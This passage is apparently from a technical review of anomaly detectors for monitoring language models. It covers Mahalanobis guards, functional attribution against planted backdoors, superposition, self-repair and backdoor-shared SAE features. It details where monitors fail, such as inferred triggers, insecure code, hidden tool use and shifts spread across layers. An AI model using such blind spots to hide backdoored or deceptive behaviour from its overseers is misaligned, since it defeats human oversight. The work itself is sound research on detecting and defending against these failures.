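Feng and colleagues trained guard models of three sizes from each of two families, Qwen2.5 (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 to 27 billion). They added a Mahalanobis distance score, computed from the guard's activations, to the guard's output, with the largest weight that did not reduce the guard's success on familiar unsafe conversations. They measured recall, the share of unsafe conversations flagged, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of familiar safe ones.

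Average recall rose with size in both families. It also rose for guards without an anomaly detector, so the result doesn't show how much the Mahalanobis score improved with size. In the Qwen family, the best combination of guard and anomaly detectors at 1.5 billion parameters did at least as well as a plain guard at 32 billion.

The type of failure made a much larger difference. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma guard with the Mahalanobis score, recall was 87.8% for replies that tried to control the user, 64.7% for jailbreaks, and 47.7% for scheming, but only 8.5% for hidden tool use, 2.7% for false claims about tools, and 1.8% for insecure code. Feng and colleagues point out that a model's activations can lose distinctions that did not matter in its training. A guard that never needed to tell secure code from insecure code may process both similarly, so there would be little difference for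 a detector to pick up.

Unfamiliarity alone could still produce a very high score. The same combination flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them, so these false alarms came entirely from the anomaly detector. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's trusted data reduced the false alarm rate to 7.6% without lowering average recall on the real failures.

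### Functional attribution, step by step

All the detectors so far in this section use activations or outputs from an ordinary run of the model. Functional attribution instead tests whether the model depends on the same parameters for a new input as for trusted ones. Keenan and colleagues start from the trained parameters w* and split the trusted data into a sampling set and a reference set. The procedure then has four steps:

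1. Change all the parameters slightly. Each change combines a step that lowers the loss on the sampling set, a pull back towards w*, and random noise.
2. Compute the loss on every reference input and on the new input, taking the model's original answer as correct. This needs no labels and tests the answer the model really gave.
3. Repeat many times (1,000 for the language models), so that each input has a list of losses.
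4. Correlate the new input's list with that of each reference input and average the results.

With n reference inputs zᵢ, a new input x and the model's original answer ŷ, the score is

F(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ corr[ℓ(zᵢ; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

where ℓ is the loss and the correlation runs over the changed parameters w. A low F raises the alarm.

Suppose four changes give a reference input losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. A new input with losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 has a correlation of 1 with the reference, even though its losses are twice as large. An input with losses of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 has a correlation of 0 with the reference. We can't use the reference input's losses to predict which changes will disturb the model's answer to this input, which suggests that the two answers depend on different parameters.

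### Why a backdoor should stand out

Keenan and colleagues support the method with an argument about curvature. Let g be the gradient of one input's loss, which lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter, and let g′ be the gradient for another input. For small changes in the parameters, the covariance of the two losses is approximately

gᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g′

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on trusted data, I is the identity matrix, and β and γ control how far the parameters can move. Some directions in parameter space are sharp, meaning that a small step along them greatly changes the loss on trusted data. Others are flat, meaning that the same step hardly matters.

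A backdoor that relied on sharp directions would change the model's normal answers, so ordinary testing would probably reveal it. A backdoor that leaves normal answers intact should therefore lie mostly in flat directions. The matrix in the formula does not mix different directions of curvature. In the simplest case, with one sharp and one flat direction, a normal input has g = (1, 0) and a backdoored one has g′ = (0, 1), so their covariance is zero.

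Real gradients overlap. Keenan and colleagues checked the theory on a small network of about 12,500 parameters. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared length of normal gradients, while containing the same share for backdoor gradients took the 1,605 sharpest. They also derived a product that must exceed 1 for detection to work. It grows if trusted inputs overlap more with normal inputs than with anomalous ones, or if the anomalous gradients gather in flat directions. In the small network it was 1.15, just above the limit. They note that the derivation uses an approximation not strictly valid for neural networks, and that larger models may have different properties.

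The argument also applies best to mechanisms that are separate from the model's normal work. A backdoor can stay separate because an attacker adds it to a model that already functions. A model that came to deceive people on its own might use the same planning and knowledge of people that it uses for honest tasks. Its gradients could then lie partly in sharp directions, and the correlation with trusted inputs would be higher.

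### Results on images and text

For the image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues report a defence effectiveness rating, which is the fall in the attack's success rate minus the fall in normal accuracy, plus 1, all divided by 2. A defence that changes neither scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack's success from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 93% to 90% scores (0.90 − 0.03 + 1)/2, or 0.935.

When 5% of the training images had the trigger, the best online version of functional attribution had an average rating of 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven other defences. The lead was smaller when only 0.1% of the images had the trigger (0.63 against 0.59). For each method that scores individual inputs, Keenan and colleagues used the threshold that gave the highest rating. Choosing that threshold in practice would require knowing which inputs were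 backdoored, so the ratings are better for comparing methods than for predicting how one would perform in use.

The version that averaged 0.93 uses class labels. The version for text, which takes a plain average over the trusted set, scored 0.930 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 but 0.784 on the more varied Tiny-ImageNet. Four of the seven older defences beat it there, the best scoring 0.863. This drop resembles the one on ImageNet as the number of classes grew, though the plain average did best of all on traffic signs, which also come in many classes.

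The plain average did very well on language models. The table compares it with the Mahalanobis score and TED, the topological detector. The fixed trigger is a tag in the prompt. For the inferred trigger, the prompt includes a short biography of the user, and the backdoor activates if the biography describes a software engineer.

| Trigger | Model | Training examples | Mahalanobis | TED | Functional attribution |
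|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.770 | 0.999 |
| Fixed | Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.987 |
| Fixed | Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| Inferred | Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

With the fixed trigger, the Mahalanobis score worked about as well on Llama as on Gemma, and slightly better on Llama after full training. After full training, TED was slightly better than the Mahalanobis score on Gemma but much worse on Llama, so the ranking of these two detectors did not carry over between models even with an identical backdoor.

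More training on the backdoor improved detection with the Mahalanobis score far more than changing the model did. Keenan and colleagues excluded cases where the backdoor failed to operate, so the model's response to the trigger must have become more distinct in the activations as training went on. An anomaly that a model has only recently acquired may therefore be hard to detect even when it already controls the output.

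The inferred trigger reduced the Mahalanobis score to near chance, although the backdoor worked on 97% of triggered prompts. One plausible reason is that every prompt in this test contains a biography, and normal biographies already describe people in many occupations. One more occupation may move the activations no further than the normal variation between biographies does. Keenan and colleagues ran this test only on Gemma, so it is unknown whether the anomaly would be easier to find in a larger model, which might represent the user's job more clearly.

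Training a model in certain ways can also weaken activation-based detectors, which is one reason Keenan and colleagues wanted a method that doesn't use activations.

Functional attribution's results on other anomalies were less impressive. On unfamiliar images similar to those in CIFAR-10, its better version had an AUROC of 0.865, below the 0.906 of a simple nearest-neighbour detector. It separated Alice from Bob perfectly in a quirky addition model, but this test used the offline setting and left out the harder questions that Mallen and colleagues tested on. A difference in how the model represents the two characters could have been enough to separate them.

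### What the method needs

The trusted set can be small. On one CIFAR-10 model, 50 reference images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988, and using more than 250 helped little. When 5% of the reference images secretly contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC fell only from 0.984 to 0.931 for the plain average, but from 0.997 to 0.878 for the version based on classes. For the language models, Keenan and colleagues used 313 reference inputs and another 4,096 for the sampling set, and gave the other detectors the same data. People must trust the mechanism behind each answer in the trusted set as well as the answer itself, and this is the hard part.

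The amount of computation is a bigger obstacle. With 1,000 parameter changes, the method requires running the model 1,000 times on each input. On the CIFAR-10 model, 250 changes worked nearly as well. Even if that were also true of language models, checking every request to a frontier model would take hundreds of times as much computation as an ordinary run on the same text.

Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest first running an activation-based detector that needs little compute, with a low threshold, and then using functional attribution only on the inputs it flags. This would work for the fixed trigger. For the inferred trigger, the Mahalanobis score would have to flag nearly every input to avoid missing many anomalies, which would eliminate most of the compute savings. The first detector would need to be good at catching the anomalies that matter, and nobody knows in advance which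 those are.

Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown how functional attribution's detection performance changes with model size. Its scores on Gemma and Llama are close, but two models from different developers with a fourfold difference in size are not enough to establish a trend.

### Effects of size and effects of the anomaly

Larger models gave moderate gains in the cases where they helped. Making LLaMA nine times larger added about 0.06 to the AUROC on the harder outliers, and going from Qwen2 1.5B to the 8-billion-parameter models added about 0.15, with no further gain above that size. Results varied more with the type of anomaly. Replacing the fixed trigger with the inferred one lowered the Mahalanobis score by 0.39 on the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma, and recall in a single guard model ranged from 2% to 88% depending on the failure. A result on a small model therefore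 seems to predict results for the same anomaly on a larger model better than for a different anomaly on the same small model.

Some differences in detector performance seem to come from the individual model rather than from its size or the anomaly. TED did well on Gemma and poorly on Llama, the Gaussian mixture did well on GPT-oss and less well on Gemma 4, and detectors of quirky behaviour did worse on Llama than on the equally large Mistral. A developer would therefore have to test several detectors on the model it wants to monitor, using anomalies it had planted in that model.

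Larger models most clearly improve detection of unusual content, and the improvement was greatest where normal inputs and outliers were similar. This may be because better models represent finer differences in meaning, so they place a question about an account balance further from a request for a transfer. Distillation and fine-tuning can have a similar effect without adding parameters, which suggests that the quality of the representation matters more than size.

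It is much less clear that this benefit extends to mechanistic anomalies. If a model starts producing its answers for different reasons while the requests look the same, a finer representation of the requests won't help. The model would have to represent its change of method in a way that stands out from its normal work. The Pythia results and the comparison of Gemma with Llama show no sign that planted mechanisms become harder to detect as models grow, but they stop at 12 billion parameters and mostly involve triggers visible in the prompt.

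## Theory and interpretability: are large models' mechanisms harder to single out?

Few experiments have planted a mechanism in a model with more than 12 billion parameters, so expectations about frontier models rest partly on theory and on interpretability research, which studies what the parts of a network do. That research can test the worry that superposition and mechanisms spread widely across the network make anomalies fainter in large models.

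### More features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, work from the hypothesis that a network represents each feature of its input (being in French, say) as a direction in the space of activations. If feature i is present with strength xᵢ and has the direction Wᵢ, the activations of a layer are the sum

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

A layer with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, but the number that can be *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with m. A network that uses these directions can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then interfere with each other, so when one is active, every feature with an overlapping direction seems slightly active too. If features are sparse, meaning each is rarely present, few of them interfere at once, and the next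 step of the network can filter out most of the false signals.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training tiny networks to compress artificial data through a narrow layer and rebuild it. One network had five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features were dense, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it kept four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

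*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives the calculation in compact form. The network compresses the features f into h = Wf and rebuilds them as

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and b is a learned offset. The matrix WᵀW contains the overlap of every pair of directions, so its off-diagonal entries show the interference.

Suppose five features have directions of length 1 that form a regular pentagon, so that neighbours overlap by 0.31. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, each neighbour gets a false reading of 0.31, which an offset of −0.31 removes. Suppose instead that only the two neighbours of feature 1 are active, each with strength 1. Their directions add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 1. Feature 1 alone would produce exactly the same activations at strength 0.62, so no detector that uses only this layer can tell the two cases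 apart.

A combination of features that never occurred in the trusted set could thus produce activations that look ordinary. Such an exact coincidence is far less likely with thousands of dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results apply to real networks. A more plausible problem in a real layer is that many ordinary features each overlap slightly with the direction of an anomalous one. Together they create background variation along that direction, which makes the anomaly harder to detect.

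### How width can hide an anomaly

Even without superposition, the distance score can miss an anomaly because ordinary variation in other directions hides it, as in the earlier example with 1,000 dimensions. Wider layers have more of this variation.

Suppose we rescale the activations so that trusted inputs vary independently in each of d dimensions, with a variance of 1. The squared distance D² of a normal input is then a sum of d squared standard Gaussian variables. Each has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so D² has a mean of d and a variance of 2d. If an anomaly shifts the activations by s standard deviations in one direction, the term for that direction changes from z² to (z + s)², or z² + 2sz + s². This adds s² to the mean of D² and 4s² to its variance. For large d, the AUROC is approximately

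Φ(s² / √(4d + 4s²))

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard Gaussian distribution that lies below t. A supervised probe that knows the direction has an AUROC of Φ(s/√2), which doesn't depend on d at all. The table shows the results for a shift of five standard deviations.

| Dimensions | D² of a normal input (mean ± standard deviation) | Average rise from the anomaly | AUROC of the distance | AUROC of the probe |
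|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 512 ± 32 | 25 | 0.71 | above 0.999 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 ± 91 | 25 | 0.58 | above 0.999 |
| 16,384 | 16,384 ± 181 | 25 | 0.54 | above 0.999 |

Keeping the AUROC of the distance at 0.90 would require a shift of about 7.8 standard deviations at the smallest of these widths, 12.9 at the middle one and 18.2 at the largest. The required shift therefore grows much more slowly than the width, increasing by a factor of 2.3 when the width increases by a factor of 32.

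These figures are only illustrative, partly because real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions than the layer has dimensions. If the detector kept only 200 main directions and the anomaly moved the activations along them, the same shift would give an AUROC of 0.80 at any width. But the detector would completely miss an anomaly that moved the activations only along directions it discarded.

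The table also holds the shift fixed, but the shift might grow with width. Superposition gives a way to estimate this growth. Suppose a typical input activates k features, each with strength 1, and their directions are spread evenly over m dimensions, where m is the width. The ordinary variance in any one direction is about k/m. An anomaly that activates one new feature with strength 1 shifts the activations by √(m/k) standard deviations along that feature's direction. With 100 active features, this is 2.3 standard deviations at a width of 512, 6.4 at 4,096 and 12.8 at 16,384. Under these assumptions, the AUROC *rises* with width, from 0.54 to 0.62 to 0.74.

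If the number of active features instead grew in proportion to the width, the shift would stay the same and detection would get worse, as in the table. If it grew with the square root of the width, detection would stay the same. So even in this simple model, greater width can improve or worsen detection. Barkley and colleagues found the favourable pattern in image models, though their outliers were unfamiliar images rather than anomalous mechanisms.

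### Are larger models more crowded?

The pessimistic argument usually assumes that larger models have more superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studied superposition in a toy model and in four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The paper distinguishes weak superposition, in which a network represents only the most frequent features, from strong superposition, in which it represents all features with some overlap.

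In the language models, they treated each token as a feature whose direction was the matching row of the language-model head, the matrix that turns the final activations into a score for every token. By this measure the models were in strong superposition, with many more tokens than dimensions. But the average squared overlap between directions fell roughly in proportion to 1/m as the width m grew, so tokens in wider models interfered less with each other on average.

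Geometry explains much of this. If ν directions of length 1 share m dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by

√((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

or more. For 50,000 tokens, this minimum is 0.044 at a width of 512 and 0.015 at a width of 4,096. Liu, Liu and Gore argue that interference of this kind is an important reason why larger models make better predictions. Their toy model predicts that the part of the loss that depends on size should fall as 1/m, and in the real models the fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1.

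What happens in the hidden layers, where most detectors get their activations, is less clear. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the subject, points out that the measurements support an interpretation of the head but don't identify the mechanism in the rest of the network. The head is also a special case because developers fix the vocabulary in advance, so a wider model has more room for the same tokens. In its hidden layers, it may use the extra room for new features. Any two features might overlap less than in a small model, but the total interference could still be larger if many more were active at once.

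Superposition depends on training as well as size. In the toy model, Liu, Liu and Gore could switch between weak and strong superposition at a fixed width by changing the weight decay, a training setting that normally pulls parameters towards zero. They also think models above about 70 billion parameters have grown mainly by adding layers rather than widening each layer. If so, neither the gain nor the loss from width can simply be extrapolated to the largest models.

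In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes to recognise more than 100 features in the hidden layers of seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each probe could use at most k neurons, with k ranging from 256 down to 1. If a probe works with one neuron, the model has something close to a dedicated neuron for that feature. If it needs many neurons, the feature may be spread over them, or it may combine several narrower features.

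They found clear examples of superposition, especially in the early layers. For instance, several neurons responded to the phrase "social security", but each also responded to many unrelated phrases. No single neuron reliably detected the phrase, but the sum of three neurons' activations separated it almost perfectly from everything else.

On average, features needed fewer neurons in larger models, which contradicts a premise of the pessimistic argument. Features for programming languages and facts about people became concentrated in fewer neurons as models grew. Those for parts of speech and compound words stayed about the same, and some of the simplest, such as capitalisation or spacing, were more concentrated in the smallest models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models sometimes split a broad feature into finer ones. A small model might have one neuron for text in capitals,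 while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and emphatic online posts.

This evidence weakens the assumption, but that matters less for the Mahalanobis distance than for simpler scores that treat each neuron separately, such as the diagonal distance that Min and colleagues use. A change of axes doesn't affect a refitted Mahalanobis distance, so the score is the same whether a feature uses one neuron or a mixture of fifty. With the simpler scores, a feature concentrated in one neuron is easier to detect than the same feature spread thinly over many.

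### One behaviour, many components

Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that were active almost only on French text and set one of them to zero. This raised the loss on French text by 8% on average in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The larger model had about 44 times as many neurons and the effect was 40 times smaller, so the effect of one neuron shrank roughly in proportion to its share of the network.

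In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for whole mechanisms, called circuits, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that can do a task almost as well as the whole model. They estimated how important each connection was, then looked for the smallest set that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when the other connections were given activations from a misleading prompt.

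Tigges and colleagues studied four tasks and found that the algorithms and the types of components mostly stayed the same across model sizes, but larger models used more components to implement the algorithms. In one task, the prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the model should continue with "Mary". Some attention heads lower the score of the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. The other three tasks were to choose a pronoun that fits a name, complete a date with a later year, and match a verb to its subject.

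This is encouraging if a detector has to find a change of algorithm, because experiments on small models would then study roughly the right thing. But the four tasks are so simple that all models except the smallest ended up equally good at them, and we can learn little from them about how a frontier model plans a long piece of work. Individual heads also changed roles during training while the algorithm stayed the same, so a developer would have to refit a detector after further training even if the model still worked in essentially the same way.

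Spreading a shift over more components can make it harder to detect if the components are in different layers. Within one layer, the spreading doesn't change the full distance, because D² adds up squares. After rescaling, a shift of one standard deviation in each of 25 directions raises D² by 25, as does a shift of five standard deviations in one direction. Suppose instead that the 25 small shifts are in the outputs of 25 different layers, each with 512 dimensions. The score from a detector fitted to any one layer then rises by an average of 1, which is far too small to notice. Adding the 25 scores restores the rise of 25, but it also combines the ordinary variation of 12,800 dimensions. If the layers vary independently, the AUROC of the summed score is about 0.54.

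The problem is somewhat less severe in real language models, because each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. A detector that uses the residual stream near the end of the network therefore receives the sum of all the earlier contributions. The shift builds up from layer to layer if these contributions point in a similar direction, but it may not if they point in unrelated directions or a later layer cancels them.

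### When other components take over

Networks can also compensate for a missing part. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, which removed the information it normally contributed. Then they measured how much each later layer added to the original answer's logit (its score before softmax).

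In their examples, when they disabled one attention layer, a later one contributed more. Late feed-forward layers, which usually lower the likeliest answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. This was surprising because the developers had never trained the model with parts switched off, a common technique that would lead it to develop backups.

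Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled single attention heads in several families of models as they processed ordinary text. They define self-repair as the actual change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

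They found self-repair in models of different families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from prompt to prompt. Sometimes it overcompensated, so that the model did better without the head. Possibly 30% of the self-repair needed no backup component, because the network rescales its activations to a standard size before the final step. Disabling a head usually makes the total activation smaller, so the rescaling amplifies whatever remains, including other evidence for the same answer.

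Self-repair is a problem for methods that judge a component by removing it and observing the output. If a component adds 2 to the logit of a harmful answer and the rest of the network makes up 70% of the drop, removing the component lowers the logit by only 0.6, so it looks much less important than it is. Attribution-based detectors could have the same problem if they estimate the effect of such a removal. The ordinary Mahalanobis score is unaffected because it is computed on an intact network.

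Backups also make it harder to define a mechanistic anomaly. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the one that normally produces the answer or the one that would take over without it. If a backup produced the usual answer to a harmless but awkward question, a strict detector would flag it because the answer came from a different mechanism. These experiments don't show how often backups take over in normal use, because the researchers disabled the components themselves. But Rushing and Nanda saw self-repair in models with as few as 160 million parameters, so tests on small models already include the problem to some degree, and its existence alone is no reason to expect a sudden failure at larger sizes.

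### Unusual inputs can activate more features

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) found in *At the Edge of Understanding* that unusual inputs can make a model's activations more complicated, whereas the concern so far has been that an anomaly disappears among the model's ordinary features. They trained a small, 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on simple stories without typing errors, then fitted sparse autoencoders to its activations and added errors to the text. When every word contained an error, the model activated nearly 30% more features than on clean text.

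They repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B with exam questions. With errors in 75% of the words, the number of active features rose by up to 10.2%. This rise was smaller than the small model's, but the difference is poor evidence about the effect of model size. The small model had never seen a typing error, while Llama had presumably seen many in its training data, so the same errors were less unusual for it.

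To score an input, Suresh and colleagues combined two signs of unfamiliarity in what they call an energy score:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σᵢ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here x is the list of activations, z is the strengths of the autoencoder's features, and Dz is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x from z. The first term is the reconstruction error divided by its usual size, s. In the second term, pᵢ is the share of training examples on which feature i is active, and at equal strength, rarer features add more to the score. A feature with strength 1 adds 4.6 if it is active on 1% of examples, adds nothing if it is active on half of them, and subtracts 2.2 if it is active on 90%.

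On the small GPT-2, the energy score separated clean text from text with errors in 20% of the words with an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.762 for the Mahalanobis distance. With errors in 80% of the words, the AUROCs were 0.999 and 0.982. At the lower error rate, the two measures were almost uncorrelated (−0.07), so they seem to respond to different aspects of the activations. By contrast, on the quirky Llama models, counting new autoencoder features worked and failed in the same places as the Mahalanobis distance. Suresh and colleagues had the advantage of autoencoders trained on the same model and text that defined normal.

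Their test on jailbreaks is closer to what a monitor would have to do. Of 9,938 jailbreak prompts, 4,571 succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B. The successful ones activated more features at the last token of the prompt. But a detector based on the number of extra features distinguished successful from failed attempts with only 67.8% accuracy, compared with 54% for guessing that every attempt failed.

Extra features also don't necessarily mean that anything is wrong. In the GPT-2 model, the average energy score was 527.9 for the training stories, 568.7 for stories with errors in half of the words, and 600.4 for Shakespeare. The score measures how unfamiliar the writing is, so good writing can score higher than damaged text. Deception could also go undetected if it involved only the concepts the model uses in honest work.

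### Different backdoors can share the same features

At least some planted anomalies involve far fewer than thousands of features. If every anomaly spread over thousands, larger models might well be hopeless to monitor in this way. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) planted several backdoors in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and its backdoored version, then ranked sparse autoencoder features by how much their average strength differed between the two.

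They first compared three backdoors in Qwen3 8B. One made the model comply with harmful requests, one made it refuse to work without a password, and one made it reply with a fixed threatening message. In a dictionary of about 65,000 features, five were among the ten most changed for at least two of the three backdoors.

To test whether these features cause the behaviour, Mahmoud and colleagues changed the activations along each feature's direction, using backdoors that had played no part in finding the features. Suppressing one feature reduced the success of two backdoors, by 96% for one that makes the model misjudge sentiment and by 79% for one that makes it give harmful advice to users from a particular country. Strengthening another feature produced the same two behaviours on 89% and 78% of prompts without a trigger. At least for these backdoors, the features are therefore part of the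 mechanism and not just a by-product of unusual words in the prompt.

They also used such features to tell triggered prompts from clean ones. The table gives AUROCs for the best single feature, for a classifier trained on ten features, and for a single direction computed as the difference between average activations on triggered and clean prompts.

| Model | Best single feature | Classifier on ten features | Difference of averages |
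|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.822 | 0.784 | 0.651 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.780 | 0.677 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.797 | 0.662 | 0.672 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.697 | 0.740 | 0.650 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.868 | 0.807 | 0.629 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.813 | 0.601 | 0.493 |

The best single feature was about as good on Qwen3 32B as on the 8-billion-parameter model. The classifier got worse with size in the Qwen family and better in the Gemma family. Part of the decline in Qwen may come from the autoencoders, because those for the two larger models had only about 16,000 features. Six models are too few to be conclusive, but there is no sign here that a backdoor's trace disappears as a model approaches 32 billion parameters.

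None of these methods is an anomaly detector in the sense used here. The classifier learned from labelled examples of one backdoor, and Mahmoud and colleagues applied it unchanged to the others. They needed the trigger and a clean copy of the model to find the features. Someone who suspects that a model developed a bad mechanism during its original training has neither.

Detection would be much easier, though, if developers knew which features to monitor. In the earlier calculation, a shift of five standard deviations was nearly undetectable in a layer with 16,384 dimensions. If a detector measured the distance over only five relevant features, the same shift would give an AUROC above 0.99. A developer could plant several backdoors in its own model, find the features they share, and monitor those features for other backdoors without knowing their triggers.

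This would work only if the anomalies that matter use the same features, and the experiments include an exception. Mahmoud and colleagues planted the sentiment backdoor once by fine-tuning and once by editing the model's parameters. Suppressing the most effective shared feature reduced the fine-tuned version's success by 96% but the edited version's by only 42%. Both versions had the same kind of harmful behaviour, so how a mechanism gets into a model seems to affect which features it uses. A mechanism that arose in ordinary training might overlap even less with the shared features.

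## Theory and usage data: how varied normal behaviour raises false alarms

An anomaly that leaves a clear trace is still hard to act on if harmless inputs leave traces just as large. A classifier of handwritten digits has ten kinds of normal input, so a trusted set of a few thousand images can include hundreds of examples of each. A general assistant writes code, translates letters, plays characters in stories and runs software tools for hours, so any trusted set will include many examples of some tasks and none of others.

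### What people use assistants for

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how people use their models. In *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) matched November 2025 conversations with its assistant Claude to O*NET, a US list of the tasks that make up people's jobs. The conversations included more than 3,000 of these tasks. The most common, correcting errors in software, made up 6% of use, and the ten most common made up 24%. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the top ten's share had fallen to 19% by February 2026, partly because more people were asking about topics such as sport and home maintenance.

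In the November figures, about 3,000 other tasks make up the remaining 76% of conversations. If these tasks were all equally common, each would account for about one conversation in 4,000. A trusted set of 10,000 random conversations would then contain two or three examples of each on average, and about 8% of the tasks would not appear. Real shares are uneven, so many tasks must be rarer than one in 4,000. A task that accounts for one conversation in 40,000 has a 78% chance of being absent from the trusted set.

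The list of tasks is fairly stable. Almost all the tasks in the February sample had appeared in an earlier one, so a developer could cover most of them by collecting trusted data for long enough. However, O*NET is a fixed list, so new activities get counted under old headings. The same heading can also cover very different ways of working. In the June edition of the same series, Anthropic (2026) found that a typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical session in Claude Code, a tool that lets the model work more independently, took a single prompt.

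The mix also changes with the calendar. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Such changes can cause false alarms even when every kind of input is in the trusted set. If tax questions made up 0.2% of requests in May and a detector fitted that month wrongly flagged half of them, they would add 0.1 percentage points to its false-alarm rate in May and 0.8 points at the next deadline. A change in proportions probably also hurt detection on the science questions put to quirky models.

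OpenAI's usage data show that a rare category can still contain millions of messages a day. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted messages from consumer accounts by topic. Nearly 80% fell under practical guidance, seeking information or writing. Programming made up 4.2%, relationships and personal reflection 1.9%, and games and role play 0.4%. But people were sending 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and 0.4% of that is more than 10 million.

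New features can change what counts as normal within months. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), making and analysing images and other media grew to 7.8% of messages after a new image model came out in April 2026, and to more than a tenth in Brazil and Colombia. A detector fitted in March would have had a smaller share of these messages in its training data than in the traffic it later monitored. All of these OpenAI figures probably understate the variety of technical work, because *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, leaves out business accounts and the coding agent Codex.

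### More clusters give an outlier more chances

Huang and Li found in experiments that the softmax baseline misses more outliers as an image classifier gets more classes. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) proves a related result for a score based on distances.

They assume that normal activations form k equally common clusters, one for each class. Every cluster is Gaussian, with a variance of 1 in each dimension and no correlations. The outliers form one more Gaussian of the same shape, whose centre is at the same distance r from every class centre. The lines from the outliers' centre to the class centres are at right angles to each other, so any two class centres are √2·r apart. The score of an input x is

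ES(x) = Σⱼ exp(−½‖x − μⱼ‖²)

where μⱼ is the centre of class j. This is a score of normality, so it is high when x lies near at least one class. The gap D between the average score of normal inputs and that of outliers is then

D = A(0) − A(r) + (k − 1)(A(√2·r) − A(r))

Here A(γ) is the average of one term of the sum when x comes from a cluster centred at distance γ from that term's centre. A decreases with distance and √2·r > r, so the last bracket is negative and each new class reduces the gap by the same amount. The new class's centre is closer to the outliers than to the other classes' normal inputs, so it raises the outliers' scores more.

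How much this matters depends on r. For these Gaussians, A(γ) is proportional to exp(−γ²/4). At r = 4, the gap in units of A(0) is 0.98 with one class, 0.82 with ten and 0.10 with fifty, and it turns negative at 56 classes. At r = 10, a hundred classes shrink it by only about one part in a billion.

Yet in Morteza and Li's simulations, detection became worse between ten and a hundred classes even at r = 10, in 512 dimensions. The average score is a poor guide here because a few points very close to a centre dominate it. The distance from an outlier to the *nearest* class centre is more useful. It tends to shrink as classes are added, because the outlier has more chances of being close to a centre by luck. The square of this distance is about 612 − 20m on average, where m is the largest of k random draws from a standard Gaussian. With ten classes m is about 1.5, and with a hundred it is about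 2.5, so the average squared distance falls from 581 to 562. 95% of normal inputs have a squared distance of less than 566 from their own centre. By this rough calculation, a detector that accepts 95% of normal inputs would accept about a third of the outliers with ten classes and just over half with a hundred.

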